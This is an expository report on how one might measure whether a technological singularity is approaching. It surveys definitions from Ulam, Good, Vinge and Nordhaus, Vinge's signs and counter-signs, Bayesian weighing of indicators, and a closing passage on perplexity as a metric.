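# Measurable indicators of an approaching technological singularity

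## What is a technological singularity, and what would count as a sign of one?

A technological singularity is a proposed point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which events become very hard to predict. Mathematicians discussed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, followed by science-fiction writers and computer scientists, and more recently an economist tested a version of it against American statistics. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and reported that some critics would rather avoid it. The evidence to look for when judging whether a singularity is coming depends on which meaning is used.

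### Three meanings of the word

The earliest use of the term comes from Stanisław Ulam's obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The singularity here is the point at which change becomes too fast for people to follow. Ulam reported the conversation in a single sentence, without giving a date, a cause or a unit for measuring progress, and without mentioning intelligent machines.

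In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and people would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

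Good also answered an objection that B. V. Bowden had raised on British television in 1962, that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when human brains are so much easier to make in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor bargain, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If he was right, the interval between machines that match people and machines that far surpass them could be short, leaving little time to notice any signs. The weak point in the argument is that an explosion needs each improvement to make the next one as easy or easier. Good's definition guarantees that the machine could design a better one, but not that this condition holds, and he said only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

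Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, applied the word "singularity" to this mechanism at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) took von Neumann to be thinking of "normal progress" and set that sense aside. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This intelligence could be a computer program, but large networks might also "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

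In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) described an economic singularity, in which growth in information technology and artificial intelligence would cross a boundary after which economic growth would rise rapidly as improvements spread from one industry to another. Fast computers alone are not enough to cause this. Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, halving about every eleven months, but productivity growth in the wider economy did not accelerate to match.

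Nordhaus explains that an economy needs more than information, since every product takes some labour, energy and raw material. Whether growth speeds up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, producers can keep replacing scarce labour and materials with ever cheaper information, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs limit growth, and better computers eventually stop affecting the growth rate. Nordhaus ran several tests on American data and judged that the economic singularity was not near.

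### Why each meaning has its own signs

To look for a singularity in von Neumann's sense, one would track the pace of change, including how quickly new technologies appear and spread and how far ahead informed people can still forecast. For Good's and Vinge's sense, one would compare machine ability with human ability, above all at designing better machines. For the economic sense, one would use figures on output and productivity, which government statisticians already collect. The pace of change is the hardest of these to measure, because there is no agreed unit for progress as a whole.

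The three kinds of singularity need not arrive together. Herbert Simon, a computing pioneer and leading economist, wrote in 1965 that within his own time computers would be able to do anything a man can do. He also expected them to bring a continuing rise in productivity, "but not greatly accelerated". He was in effect predicting very able machines without an economic singularity. Nordhaus thought this combination unlikely, because machines that can do everything people do should raise productivity a great deal. Until someone settles whether such machines would have that effect, a record-breaking machine is evidence for Good's singularity but only indirect evidence for Nordhaus's.

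Mathematical models can also produce runaway growth without any superhuman intelligence. Sandberg describes models in which people of ordinary intelligence do all the inventing. A larger population produces more inventions, the inventions support a still larger population, and the cycle speeds up until the equations break down. So faster economic growth would not by itself prove that anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine.

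### Three shapes of growth

Most proposed signs are quantities that grow, so the argument often turns on *how* they grow. Three shapes come up repeatedly.

Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, like savings at fixed interest, so the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve.

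The table gives an invented example of each. All three quantities start at 100 and reach 200 after ten years.

| Year | Exponential (doubles every 10 years) | Hyperbolic (infinite at year 20) | Logistic (ceiling of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 141 | 133 | 146 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 283 | 400 | 254 |
| 19 | 373 | 2,000 | 292 |
| 20 | 400 | no finite value | 300 |

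The exponential quantity grows at about 7% a year throughout. The hyperbolic one starts more slowly, at 5%, but its rate reaches 10% by year 10 and 20% by year 15. The logistic one starts fastest, at about 8%, but its rate falls below 3% by year 20. Over the first ten years, the three columns are so close that modest measurement errors could hide the difference. The difference is obvious by year 19, but that is only one year before the hyperbolic quantity becomes infinite.

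Steady exponential growth, however fast, does not single out any year as the year of a singularity, because each stretch of the curve looks like every other stretch at a different scale. A hyperbolic curve, by contrast, approaches infinity at a specific date. In a famous example from 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that if the human population went on growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, but population growth had already stopped following the hyperbolic curve by the 1970s.

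A technological singularity does not require anything to become infinite. Vinge (2005), in notes for a conference talk, explained that he used the word by analogy with mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Sandberg lists infinite progress among his nine meanings of the term but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He complains that the word has led some readers to dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible. A hyperbolic formula for growth, such as that of the world's population, reaches infinity at a finite date. It may describe real growth well for a long time and then stop applying shortly before that date. In that case the date marks a change, but the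 formula does not show what kind.

Some writers use "singularity" for the midpoint of a logistic curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow (year 10 in the table). This use of the word is odd because growth then levels off, but it shows that a period of very rapid change can be the middle of an ordinary S-curve.

### Indicators and counter-indicators

In this report, an indicator is a quantity or event, observable in advance, that is more likely if a singularity is near than if it is not. A counter-indicator is an observation that is more likely if no singularity is coming, or none soon. Something a singularity would produce is therefore not an indicator if it is at least as likely without one. Vinge proposed symptoms of both kinds in 1993.

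An indicator's timing matters as much as its direction. Economists who study booms and recessions have long sorted their statistics by timing, and the Conference Board's *How Are Business Cycles Measured?* (2022) gives the standard terms. Leading indicators move ahead of the business cycle, while coincident indicators, such as employment, production, income and sales, move with it. A leading sign of a singularity would come before the event and give warning, while a coincident sign would come with it and could only confirm it.

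The same observation may be a coincident sign of one kind of singularity and a leading sign of another. If AI systems entirely took over the design of better AI systems, that would be a coincident sign of Good's intelligence explosion, because it is how the explosion starts. It would be a leading sign of Nordhaus's economic singularity, perhaps by years, since factories, laws and habits would still have to change before national output rose. Other signs are trailing, meaning that they show up late. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classes standard tests of AI ability as leading indicators, because systems can do a task before anyone adopts them for it. It classes information about how AI companies use their own systems as trailing.

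Economists can identify leading indicators of recessions by checking which statistics turned down first in many past ones, as they have done since Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns began this work at the National Bureau of Economic Research. No technological singularity has occurred, so any claim that a quantity is a leading sign of one rests on a theory of how the event would unfold.

On some theories, a singularity would come with little or no warning. Vinge distinguished a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years and people may dispute when it began and ended, from a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. A sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Sandberg puts into simple equations, suggests that even steady progress could take people by surprise. In it, machine ability rises steadily from a very low level, but people barely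 notice because they are poor at telling one degree of stupidity from another. When machine ability crosses the narrow range in which humans differ, the same steady progress looks like a sudden leap. For those who find these theories plausible, a decade without obvious signs is weaker evidence against a singularity than it might seem.

### The trouble with fast but ordinary progress

The main rival to a singularity as an explanation of rapid change is the view that AI should be treated like any other powerful general-purpose technology, such as electricity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for this view since 2025. In a guide to their thesis, *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI's effects on society to be profound but gradual, because organisations must turn new capabilities into products, people must learn to use them, and institutions must adapt.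 The thesis does not require AI itself to stop improving. They wrote that readers persuaded by a disappointing product release might have misunderstood the thesis, and that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either.

That position is reasonable, but it makes the most popular signs much weaker evidence. If the ordinary view also predicts rapid gains in machine ability, another rapid gain does little to support the singularity view instead.

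Participants in the 2025 workshop ran into the same problem over the automation of AI research. Toner and colleagues describe two paths on which AI does a growing share of that research. On one, each advance speeds up the next, and an intelligence explosion follows. On the other, AI makes too few discoveries to keep the process going, and its abilities level off. The early stages of the two look much alike. Participants could also explain away evidence against their view. AI systems at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, which one side could read as a sign of limited general intelligence and the other as a flaw in the software tools that better engineering would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, those who expected fast progress saw momentum, while the doubters replied that these were the easy tasks, and that automating them quickly meant reaching the next obstacle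 quickly. The report concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

An economy that doubled in size within a year would be very hard to explain by gradual adoption. But growth in output would coincide with an economic singularity rather than precede it, and it may be a late sign of Good's intelligence explosion. Better test scores and more automated research could appear early enough to be useful, but fast, ordinary progress would produce most of these early signs too.

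## Which signs did Vernor Vinge say to watch for?

Vinge published his first list of signs in 1993 and kept revising it for almost twenty years in talks, interviews and an article for engineers. Many later lists resemble his. From the start he also named signs that no singularity was coming, and he eventually described these in more detail than the signs that one was. He still believed that a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future.

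### The symptoms of 1993

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the version of his essay that he gave to NASA, Vinge (1993) set his window at 2005 to 2030. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for thirty years. He based the window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, most participants had expected computers to match the raw power of the brain between 2002 and 2032. Software would probably take longer. Vinge expected many false starts, with self-aware machines arriving only after hardware was well past the power of the brain. Some years of very powerful computers without intelligence would therefore fit his forecast.

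Vinge wrote that people should see "symptoms" as the singularity approached. Automation would take over "higher and higher level jobs". He noted that programs for algebra and computer-aided design already spared people most low-level drudgery, and that truly productive work was becoming limited to a smaller and more elite part of humanity. This process would end in *true* technological unemployment, by which, he explained five years later, he meant lasting unemployment rather than jobs moving from one sector to another.

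Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster, and even radical ones to soon seem ordinary. When he began writing fiction, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. That was the only measurement he offered for any symptom, and he dropped it when the essay appeared in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* later that year. He had also told NASA that "we are seeing" the old predictions of technological unemployment come true, but in the magazine he wrote that "we will see" it.

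Two of the symptoms concern people's ideas about the future. Science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations soon led to things they could not picture, and Vinge expected other creative people to have the same difficulty. He also expected the idea of a singularity to become commonplace as the event approached. The second is a poor sign because successful books and films could make the idea popular whether or not it was true.

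Vinge's sign against a singularity was a levelling off of hardware improvement in the early 2000s. He thought this would happen if machines cannot think, or if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected the second, which might leave the computers of the day short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In either case, no machine would become clever enough to take over the design of new chips, the work would grow too complex for people alone, and progress would slow. The world would have very powerful hardware and superb signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be "an end of progress".

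### Telling one future from another

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to criticise the idea of the singularity. Thirteen of them sent comments, and Vinge replied (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). His replies are the best account of what his lists were for. He preferred to imagine several plausible futures and ask what people would see on the way to each, rather than claim to know the future.

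One of Vinge's exercises was to pretend that it is 2050, that no singularity has happened, and that someone has to write an essay on why this was obvious all along. His own best explanation was a law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this law, the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power (speed, bandwidth and memory).

With base-10 logarithms and k set to 1, raising H from 10 to 100 doubles E, from 1 to 2. Raising H from one million to ten million is also a tenfold improvement in hardware, but it raises E only from 6 to 7, or about 17%. Even if hardware kept doubling forever, each doubling would add the same amount to software effectiveness, which would be a smaller and smaller share of the total. Vinge did not claim that the law was true. He called his wording "a bungle" because he had given no way to measure the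 effectiveness of software, so anyone who wants to test the law has to supply one.

If Murphy's Counterpoint held, engineers would keep trying and failing to build large, complex systems. But Vinge considered failures alone weak evidence, because some disasters would also happen on the way to a singularity. He thought it better to watch how people build very large systems. If they still treated the work as "software engineering", with deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they began to get results from powerful computers with non-deterministic methods that resemble biology, he thought a singularity was likely, and that ten or fifteen years later the most powerful systems might be best described in terms of animals. He called this "a striking and important symptom", but warned that the whole passage was more speculative than usual.

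Vinge expected people to trust their lives to extremely large systems that were as unpredictable as animals. This may seem reckless, but he thought the biological approach would prove more reliable in systems of that size. He also noted that people had depended on animals in matters of life and death before, and gave Lassie as an example.

Vinge also wrote that if a singularity was truly developing, the most effective research organisations would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists, engineers and business people. He was replying to Sandberg, who had written that such people were needed to make growth even faster. Vinge did not explain why the shortages would not occur, but presumably machines would be doing more of the work.

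By 2003, when Vinge annotated his 1993 essay for republication, his main doubt had moved from hardware to software. He wrote that the essay's passage on hardware progress levelling off had missed the strongest argument against a singularity, which was that people might build machines with enough raw power and still not know how to organise the parts. He said that two of the most important trends to watch were progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological methods to huge networks and parallel computers.

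In April 2005, Vinge (2005) told the USENIX conference, a meeting of computing professionals, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated." He also advised against single grand projections. He recommended scenario planning, in which planners work out a variety of credible futures and then watch for symptoms of each. They can seize opportunities as these appear, or perhaps prevent a future they dislike. His example was the future of oil prices and the founders of the Global Business Network (GBN), a consultancy that became known for its scenarios. He told his audience to admit that the approach does not cover every possible surprise, but said it was more flexible than "betting the farm on one vision of the future".

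Three of his four scenarios that day were based on possible outcomes of exponential growth in hardware. Growth might collapse in a catastrophe, perhaps because so much of civilisation depends on semiconductors that could all fail together. It might level off, leaving programmers to patch old code indefinitely, a future he named "Legacy Software Forever". Or it might continue long enough to produce a singularity. The fourth scenario, a state that uses computers to enforce its laws everywhere, did not correspond to any of these outcomes.

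Vinge listed "more and more software bloat with less and less payoff" and enormous project failures as signs of a levelling off. If such problems persisted, research in physics and materials science would flounder and hardware progress would slow. Simple, large structures such as memory chips would probably keep improving after other hardware had stopped.

Vinge expected software near a singularity to be wasteful too. He said it would use resources so freely that the most wasteful programmers of 2005 would look like Scrooge. A program that consumes vast computing power could therefore belong to either future, so an observer would have to consider the payoff, or what people were getting in return.

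### The Age of Failed Dreams

In a talk that September, Vinge cut the list of symptoms to three: large software projects fail, demand for hardware does not keep up with Moore's law, and software is too weak to support radical research on new hardware. Weak demand was new to the list. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) joined these symptoms into the following chain of causes.

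1. Software remains a matter of engineering. Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail in ever more spectacular ways, some so badly that their owners can only walk away.
2. Attempts at total automation fail too, with worse results. Human controllers occasionally steer two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point.
3. Customers lose interest in more advanced hardware, because no one can use it properly.
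4. Manufacturers put off their next improvements. Moore's law fails, even though engineers may see no physical barrier to going further.
5. Basic research in materials science stagnates, partly because it no longer gets new generations of computers to work with.
6. Hardware with a simple and regular structure, such as data storage, is the last to stop improving.

At the end of the chain, people have very good audio-visual entertainment and "some very large data bases (but without software to properly exploit them)". Neither artificial intelligence nor the inventions that depended on it have arrived, and most people are not surprised. Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He had used almost the same phrase in 1998 for his own science fiction, in which technical progress stops after a few hundred years and later generations look back on the present as an "era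 of failed dreams".

The first link was already visible in 2007. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a summary of the evening, includes among Vinge's examples failed projects at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the IRS. The fifth link feeds back into the fourth, somewhat like Good's intelligence explosion in reverse, because poorer research leads to poorer chips, which lead to poorer research.

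Vinge gave three explanations for why hardware progress might level off. In 1993 he said designers would be unable to cope with the complexity of new chips, in April 2005 that research would flounder, and in 2007 that customers would stop asking for more. A slowdown would not by itself show which explanation was right, or whether engineers had reached a physical limit. But in the 2007 scenario, the Age of Failed Dreams, demand falls before chips stop improving. If chips stopped improving while customers still wanted better ones, that scenario would not be the cause.

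Large databases of unread data could pile up during a period of rapid progress as well as after it ends. Vinge quoted Steve Edelson's remark that "the number of important insights that are not being made" grows exponentially, and blamed this on progress moving too fast for merely human minds. If progress slowed, people might begin to catch up, but he suspected that biologists would still fill their databases faster than anyone could analyse them. In 2007 he described a more specific sign than unread data, in which storage keeps growing but the software for using it does not improve.

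Vinge did not think this future was the most likely. When an interviewer asked him that year what might prevent a singularity, he ranked physical disasters as the most probable cause, above all nuclear war between states, according to Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*. He thought it less likely that people would never work out "how to connect the parts", although he believed that most thoughtful scepticism rested on this possibility. He thought it even less likely that people had drastically misjudged the brain's computing power, the worry behind his counter-sign of 1993.

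### A shrinking archipelago

*IEEE Spectrum* devoted its June 2008 issue to the singularity. Zorpette and Horgan (2008), in *The Singularity*, opened the issue with an introduction and a sceptical essay on consciousness, and the editors asked Vinge to close it. Another contributor, the philosopher Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, attacked extrapolating exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Vinge (2008), in *Signs of the singularity*, agreed that using trends for outright forecasting invites embarrassment.

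He still thought that two trends at least raised the possibility. Life has tended toward greater complexity over a very long time, and computer hardware had been improving exponentially for decades. The hardware trend came with a condition: people would keep paying for better chips as long as programmers could make good use of them. This is the chain of 2007 when every step in it works.

For one of his signs, Vinge borrowed an image from Hanson, whose essay *Economics Of The Singularity* appeared in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum. Hanson pictured all tasks as a landscape. The work that people do best, such as gourmet cooking or elite hairdressing, is on high ground, and the work that machines do best is under the sea. As machines become cheaper or smarter, the water rises. Vinge wrote that the tasks only people could do had once formed a whole continent, but had become an archipelago by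 the end of the 1900s. He asked whether any of the islands was safe from the water.

An observer could in principle use the image to map the old symptom about higher-level jobs. This would be difficult, because the number of tasks in a job depends on who draws up the list. A smaller island is also not necessarily a poorer one. Hanson noted that most tasks complement one another, so when machines do some of them better, doing the others well becomes more valuable.

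Vinge also described five paths to a singularity and expected some combination of them. Four correspond to the routes he had named in 1993, including artificial intelligence and the internet together with its users. The fifth, "Digital Gaia", is a network of tiny processors inside everyday objects that becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.

The paths differ in how easily people could tell that a singularity had happened. A singularity through the internet would be the most open to dispute, because there might be no explicit evidence of a superhuman player. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, since ordinary objects would begin to behave strangely. The AI path could bring a hard takeoff. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes Vinge's description of how one might begin, in which a research group is trying variations on its general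 theory when one experiment "finally gets things right".

### Early readings

By 2010, Vinge's friends were asking whether the singularity was on schedule. In a talk at a conference on applications of artificial intelligence, Vinge (2010) said it was and did not change his predicted dates. He thought that nobody had learned anything more about the world after a singularity, but that the period leading up to it was easier to study, and he suggested some signs to watch for.

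The fastest computers had reached petaflops, or a thousand trillion calculations a second, which kept hardware on the path that the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected. For Vinge, perhaps the starkest evidence of progress in AI was that computer models and Bayesian statistics, which revise probabilities as new data come in, had "taken over the sciences". He also counted people working together with the cloud as evidence of radical intellectual change. He looked forward to results in self-driving cars and machine translation over the next few years. If some problems in those fields remained unsolved, he said, they would be "revelations in themselves".

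Vinge said that watching these developments felt like seeing "not a trend, but an avalanche". He thought the range of projects that might lead to a singularity was one of the strongest arguments for expecting one. However, the signs he reported all pointed toward a singularity. His notes for the talk include no check on failing software projects or on demand for hardware, the symptoms he had told earlier audiences to watch for. Scenario planning works only if someone checks the signs both for and against a scenario.

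His later remarks added little to the lists. In an interview quoted in *The Singularity and Schools* (Danaylov, 2012), he said that he still defined the singularity as he had in 1993. He returned to the upheaval in working life in a talk at Singularity University, discussed in *Vernor Vinge on Technological Unemployment* (Perry, 2013). He said that everyone now seemed to be in a "Red Queen's race", running hard to stay in the same place, and that he, as a writer, was up against electronic books. In another interview, Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, he said that it will be "very obvious". That is more confident than his 2008 view of the internet path, but it concerns the arrival of a singularity, which may be much easier to recognise than its approach.

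### The signs in one table

Vinge attached almost no measurements to his signs. The last column below suggests quantities that someone could measure today.

| Sign | Direction | Year | What could be measured today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation reaches higher-level jobs | For | 1993 | Share of skilled tasks that AI systems complete, and the length of those tasks |
| True, lasting technological unemployment | For | 1993, 1998 | Employment rates and long-term unemployment by occupation |
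| Ideas spread faster | For | 1993 | Years from a new technology's launch to widespread use |
| Hardware curves level off | Against | 1993, 2005, 2007 | Computing power per dollar, transistors per chip |
| Leading research groups have no crippling shortage of skilled people | For | 1998 | Unfilled research posts and researchers' pay |
| Biological, non-deterministic methods take over large systems | For | 1998, 2003 | Share of major systems that engineers train instead of programming rule by rule |
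| Large software projects fail | Against | 1998, 2005, 2007 | Rates of cancellation and cost overrun |
| Software bloat brings less and less payoff | Against | 2005 | Computing power used for each unit of useful output |
| Demand for hardware falls behind Moore's law | Against | 2005, 2007 | Chip sales, orders and spending on data centres |
| Software is too weak to support hardware research | Against | 2005 | Share of chip design and materials research that software carries out |
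| Very large databases lack software to exploit them | Against | 2007 | Share of stored data that anyone analyses |
| The archipelago of human-only tasks shrinks | For | 2008 | Results of people and machines on the same broad set of tasks |
| Computer models and Bayesian methods take over the sciences | For | 2010 | Share of published research that relies on them |

Several of the signs against a singularity belong to a single chain of events that Vinge described in 2007, in which software projects fail, hardware sales fall and research then stalls. An observer who saw all three would be seeing stages of one process, and should not count them as separate pieces of evidence.

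## What makes an indicator good evidence?

Vinge named thirteen signs over the years but never explained how much any of them should change an observer's opinion. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a sign if a singularity is near divided by the probability of seeing it if none is near. A sign with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence, however spectacular it is. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

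### Weighing a single sign

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a singularity is near. The observer would then expect a singularity to be near in 20 of 100 worlds like this one. This example uses two possible signs, with invented probabilities.

One sign is that AI systems set new records on standard tests. The probability of seeing new records is 0.9 if a singularity is near and 0.6 if not, because ordinary progress also produces them. If a singularity is near in 20 of 100 possible worlds, records would appear in 18 of those 20 and in 48 of the other 80. An observer who sees records would therefore have an 18 in 66 chance, or about 27%, of being in a world near a singularity, compared with 20% before seeing them.

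The other sign is that AI systems do all the research at a leading laboratory. Its probability is 0.6 if a singularity is near and 0.1 if not. It would appear in 12 of the 20 worlds where a singularity is near and in 8 of the 80 where one is not, so seeing it raises the probability that a singularity is near to 12/(12 + 8), or 60%.

| | Test records | Automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if a singularity is near | 0.9 | 0.6 |
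| Probability if not | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 6 |
| Chance of a singularity if the sign appears | 27% | 60% |
| Chance of a singularity if it does not | 6% | 10% |

The last row shows that a weak indicator can be a useful counter-indicator. Record test scores by AI systems raise the estimated chance of a singularity only a little, but if the systems stopped setting records, that estimate would fall further than it would if no laboratory had automated its research.

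These probabilities have to come from theory, and people tend to disagree most about how likely a sign is *without* a singularity. Someone who gives ordinary progress a 0.3 probability of producing an automated laboratory, rather than 0.1, would end up with a 33% chance of a singularity instead of 60%. Writing the numbers down at least shows where people disagree.

### Signs that arrive together

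Odds are easier to work with when there are several signs. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and each new sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The automated laboratory has a ratio of 6, so it turns odds of 1 to 4 into 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

Suppose a rival laboratory then automates its research too. This is weaker evidence than the first case, because rivals hire one another's staff and copy one another's methods, so a second laboratory might well follow the first whether or not a singularity was near. If the probability that it follows is 0.9 with a singularity near and 0.6 without, the correct multiplier is 1.5, and the odds become 9 to 4, or about 69%. Multiplying by 6 again would wrongly give odds of 36 to 4, or 90%.

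The general rule is to ask how likely each new sign was under each hypothesis, given the signs already seen. Multiplying the signs' likelihood ratios is correct only if, under each hypothesis, seeing one sign doesn't change the probability of the others. Many AI indicators don't meet this condition. For example, a better underlying model may raise scores in mathematics, coding and science at once. If record scores in those three subjects each had a likelihood ratio of 6, multiplying the ratios would raise an observer's probability estimate from 20% to 98%, but if all three records had one cause, the correct estimate would be close to 60%.

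### A formula that gives 83%

Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a formal metric by using Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of a general AI that surpasses human intelligence. They chose nine classes of ability, including problem-solving, learning, creativity and the initiative to detect interesting problems. They also chose seven milestones: a computer proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996, Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the successes of four game-playing systems between 2014 and 2017. Each class started with a probability of 50%, which rose with each milestone they judged relevant. The nine results averaged 83%.

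In problem-solving, Deep Blue raised the score from 50% to 85%, a program that played an Atari game raised it to about 96%, and AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, raised it to 99%. After all seven milestones, the score was 99.9997%. The calculation treated each milestone as independent evidence, although three of them came from one company, DeepMind, and built on related methods.

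The increases also fit a calculation in which the probability of a milestone without general AI is 1 minus its probability with general AI. Bayes' rule does not require these two probabilities to add up to 1. With that shortcut, the ratio for the test records in the table above would be 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, and the records would raise the probability of a singularity from 20% to 69% instead of 27%.

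Lara and colleagues quote a rule from the mathematician George Pólya that would have guarded against reading too much into Deep Blue's win over the world chess champion. Confirming a prediction adds almost no support for a hypothesis if the prediction would have been certain even if the hypothesis were false. They also cite von Neumann's view that chess is just calculation. On that view, a computer was likely to beat the world champion sooner or later with or without general AI, so Deep Blue's win was weak evidence of progress toward general AI.

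The average also has problems. A class without evidence stays at 50%, as two of the nine did, so adding a tenth such class would lower the average to 80%. And if general AI needs all nine abilities, its probability cannot be higher than that of the least likely ability, which is 50%.

Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but its inputs are subjective probabilities that no one can measure, so two people who agreed on all seven milestones could still get very different answers. Some classes, such as "enantiodromia" (overcoming apparent logical contradictions), have no test. The milestones are all successes, so the score never falls. Lara and colleagues also accept that 83% does not give a date, so it cannot show whether a singularity is near. A more useful version would fix the milestones in advance and, before anyone reached them, ask many forecasters for both probabilities.

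### Practical requirements

An indicator needs an exact definition, so that two people with the same data get the same answer. Test scores may only rank AI systems, even though they look exact. A small increase in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the opposite, according to *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Scores that only rank systems cannot settle whether progress is speeding up. Growth curves have a similar problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that whether intelligence seems to grow faster than exponentially often depends on how one measures it.

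A precise test can also measure the wrong thing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) warns that tests of ability may not reflect how much companies have automated their research. It proposes tracking automation more directly, for example by measuring how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital.

An observer should also set a threshold before the data arrive. Without one, people can explain away almost any result, as participants in the 2025 Georgetown workshop did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* counts an economic series as strong evidence only if it is at or above the 95th percentile of the values expected from its past behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on the automation of their research, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026)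 found that neither had proposed a value that would trigger limits.

A good indicator needs data collected on the same basis for years. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, did not remain useful long enough. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best language model scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their results. Readers could mistake the resulting plateau for a slowdown in AI.

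Early warning is harder to get. Some proposed measures, such as the rate of defects in AI-assisted work and the time needed to discover them, are lagging indicators. Earlier signs give more time but are more ambiguous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that measurements over a limited stretch of growth can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth.

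Finally, an indicator should be hard to game, meaning that the people it measures should not be able to change the number without changing what it stands for. This requirement was central to a dispute between two leading AI companies in late 2026.

### The dispute over perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. This average is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. A model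 that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore saw progress in prediction as the key to understanding progress in AI. He proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's figures even though they would help its competitors. OpenAI has also suggested using perplexity to define limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

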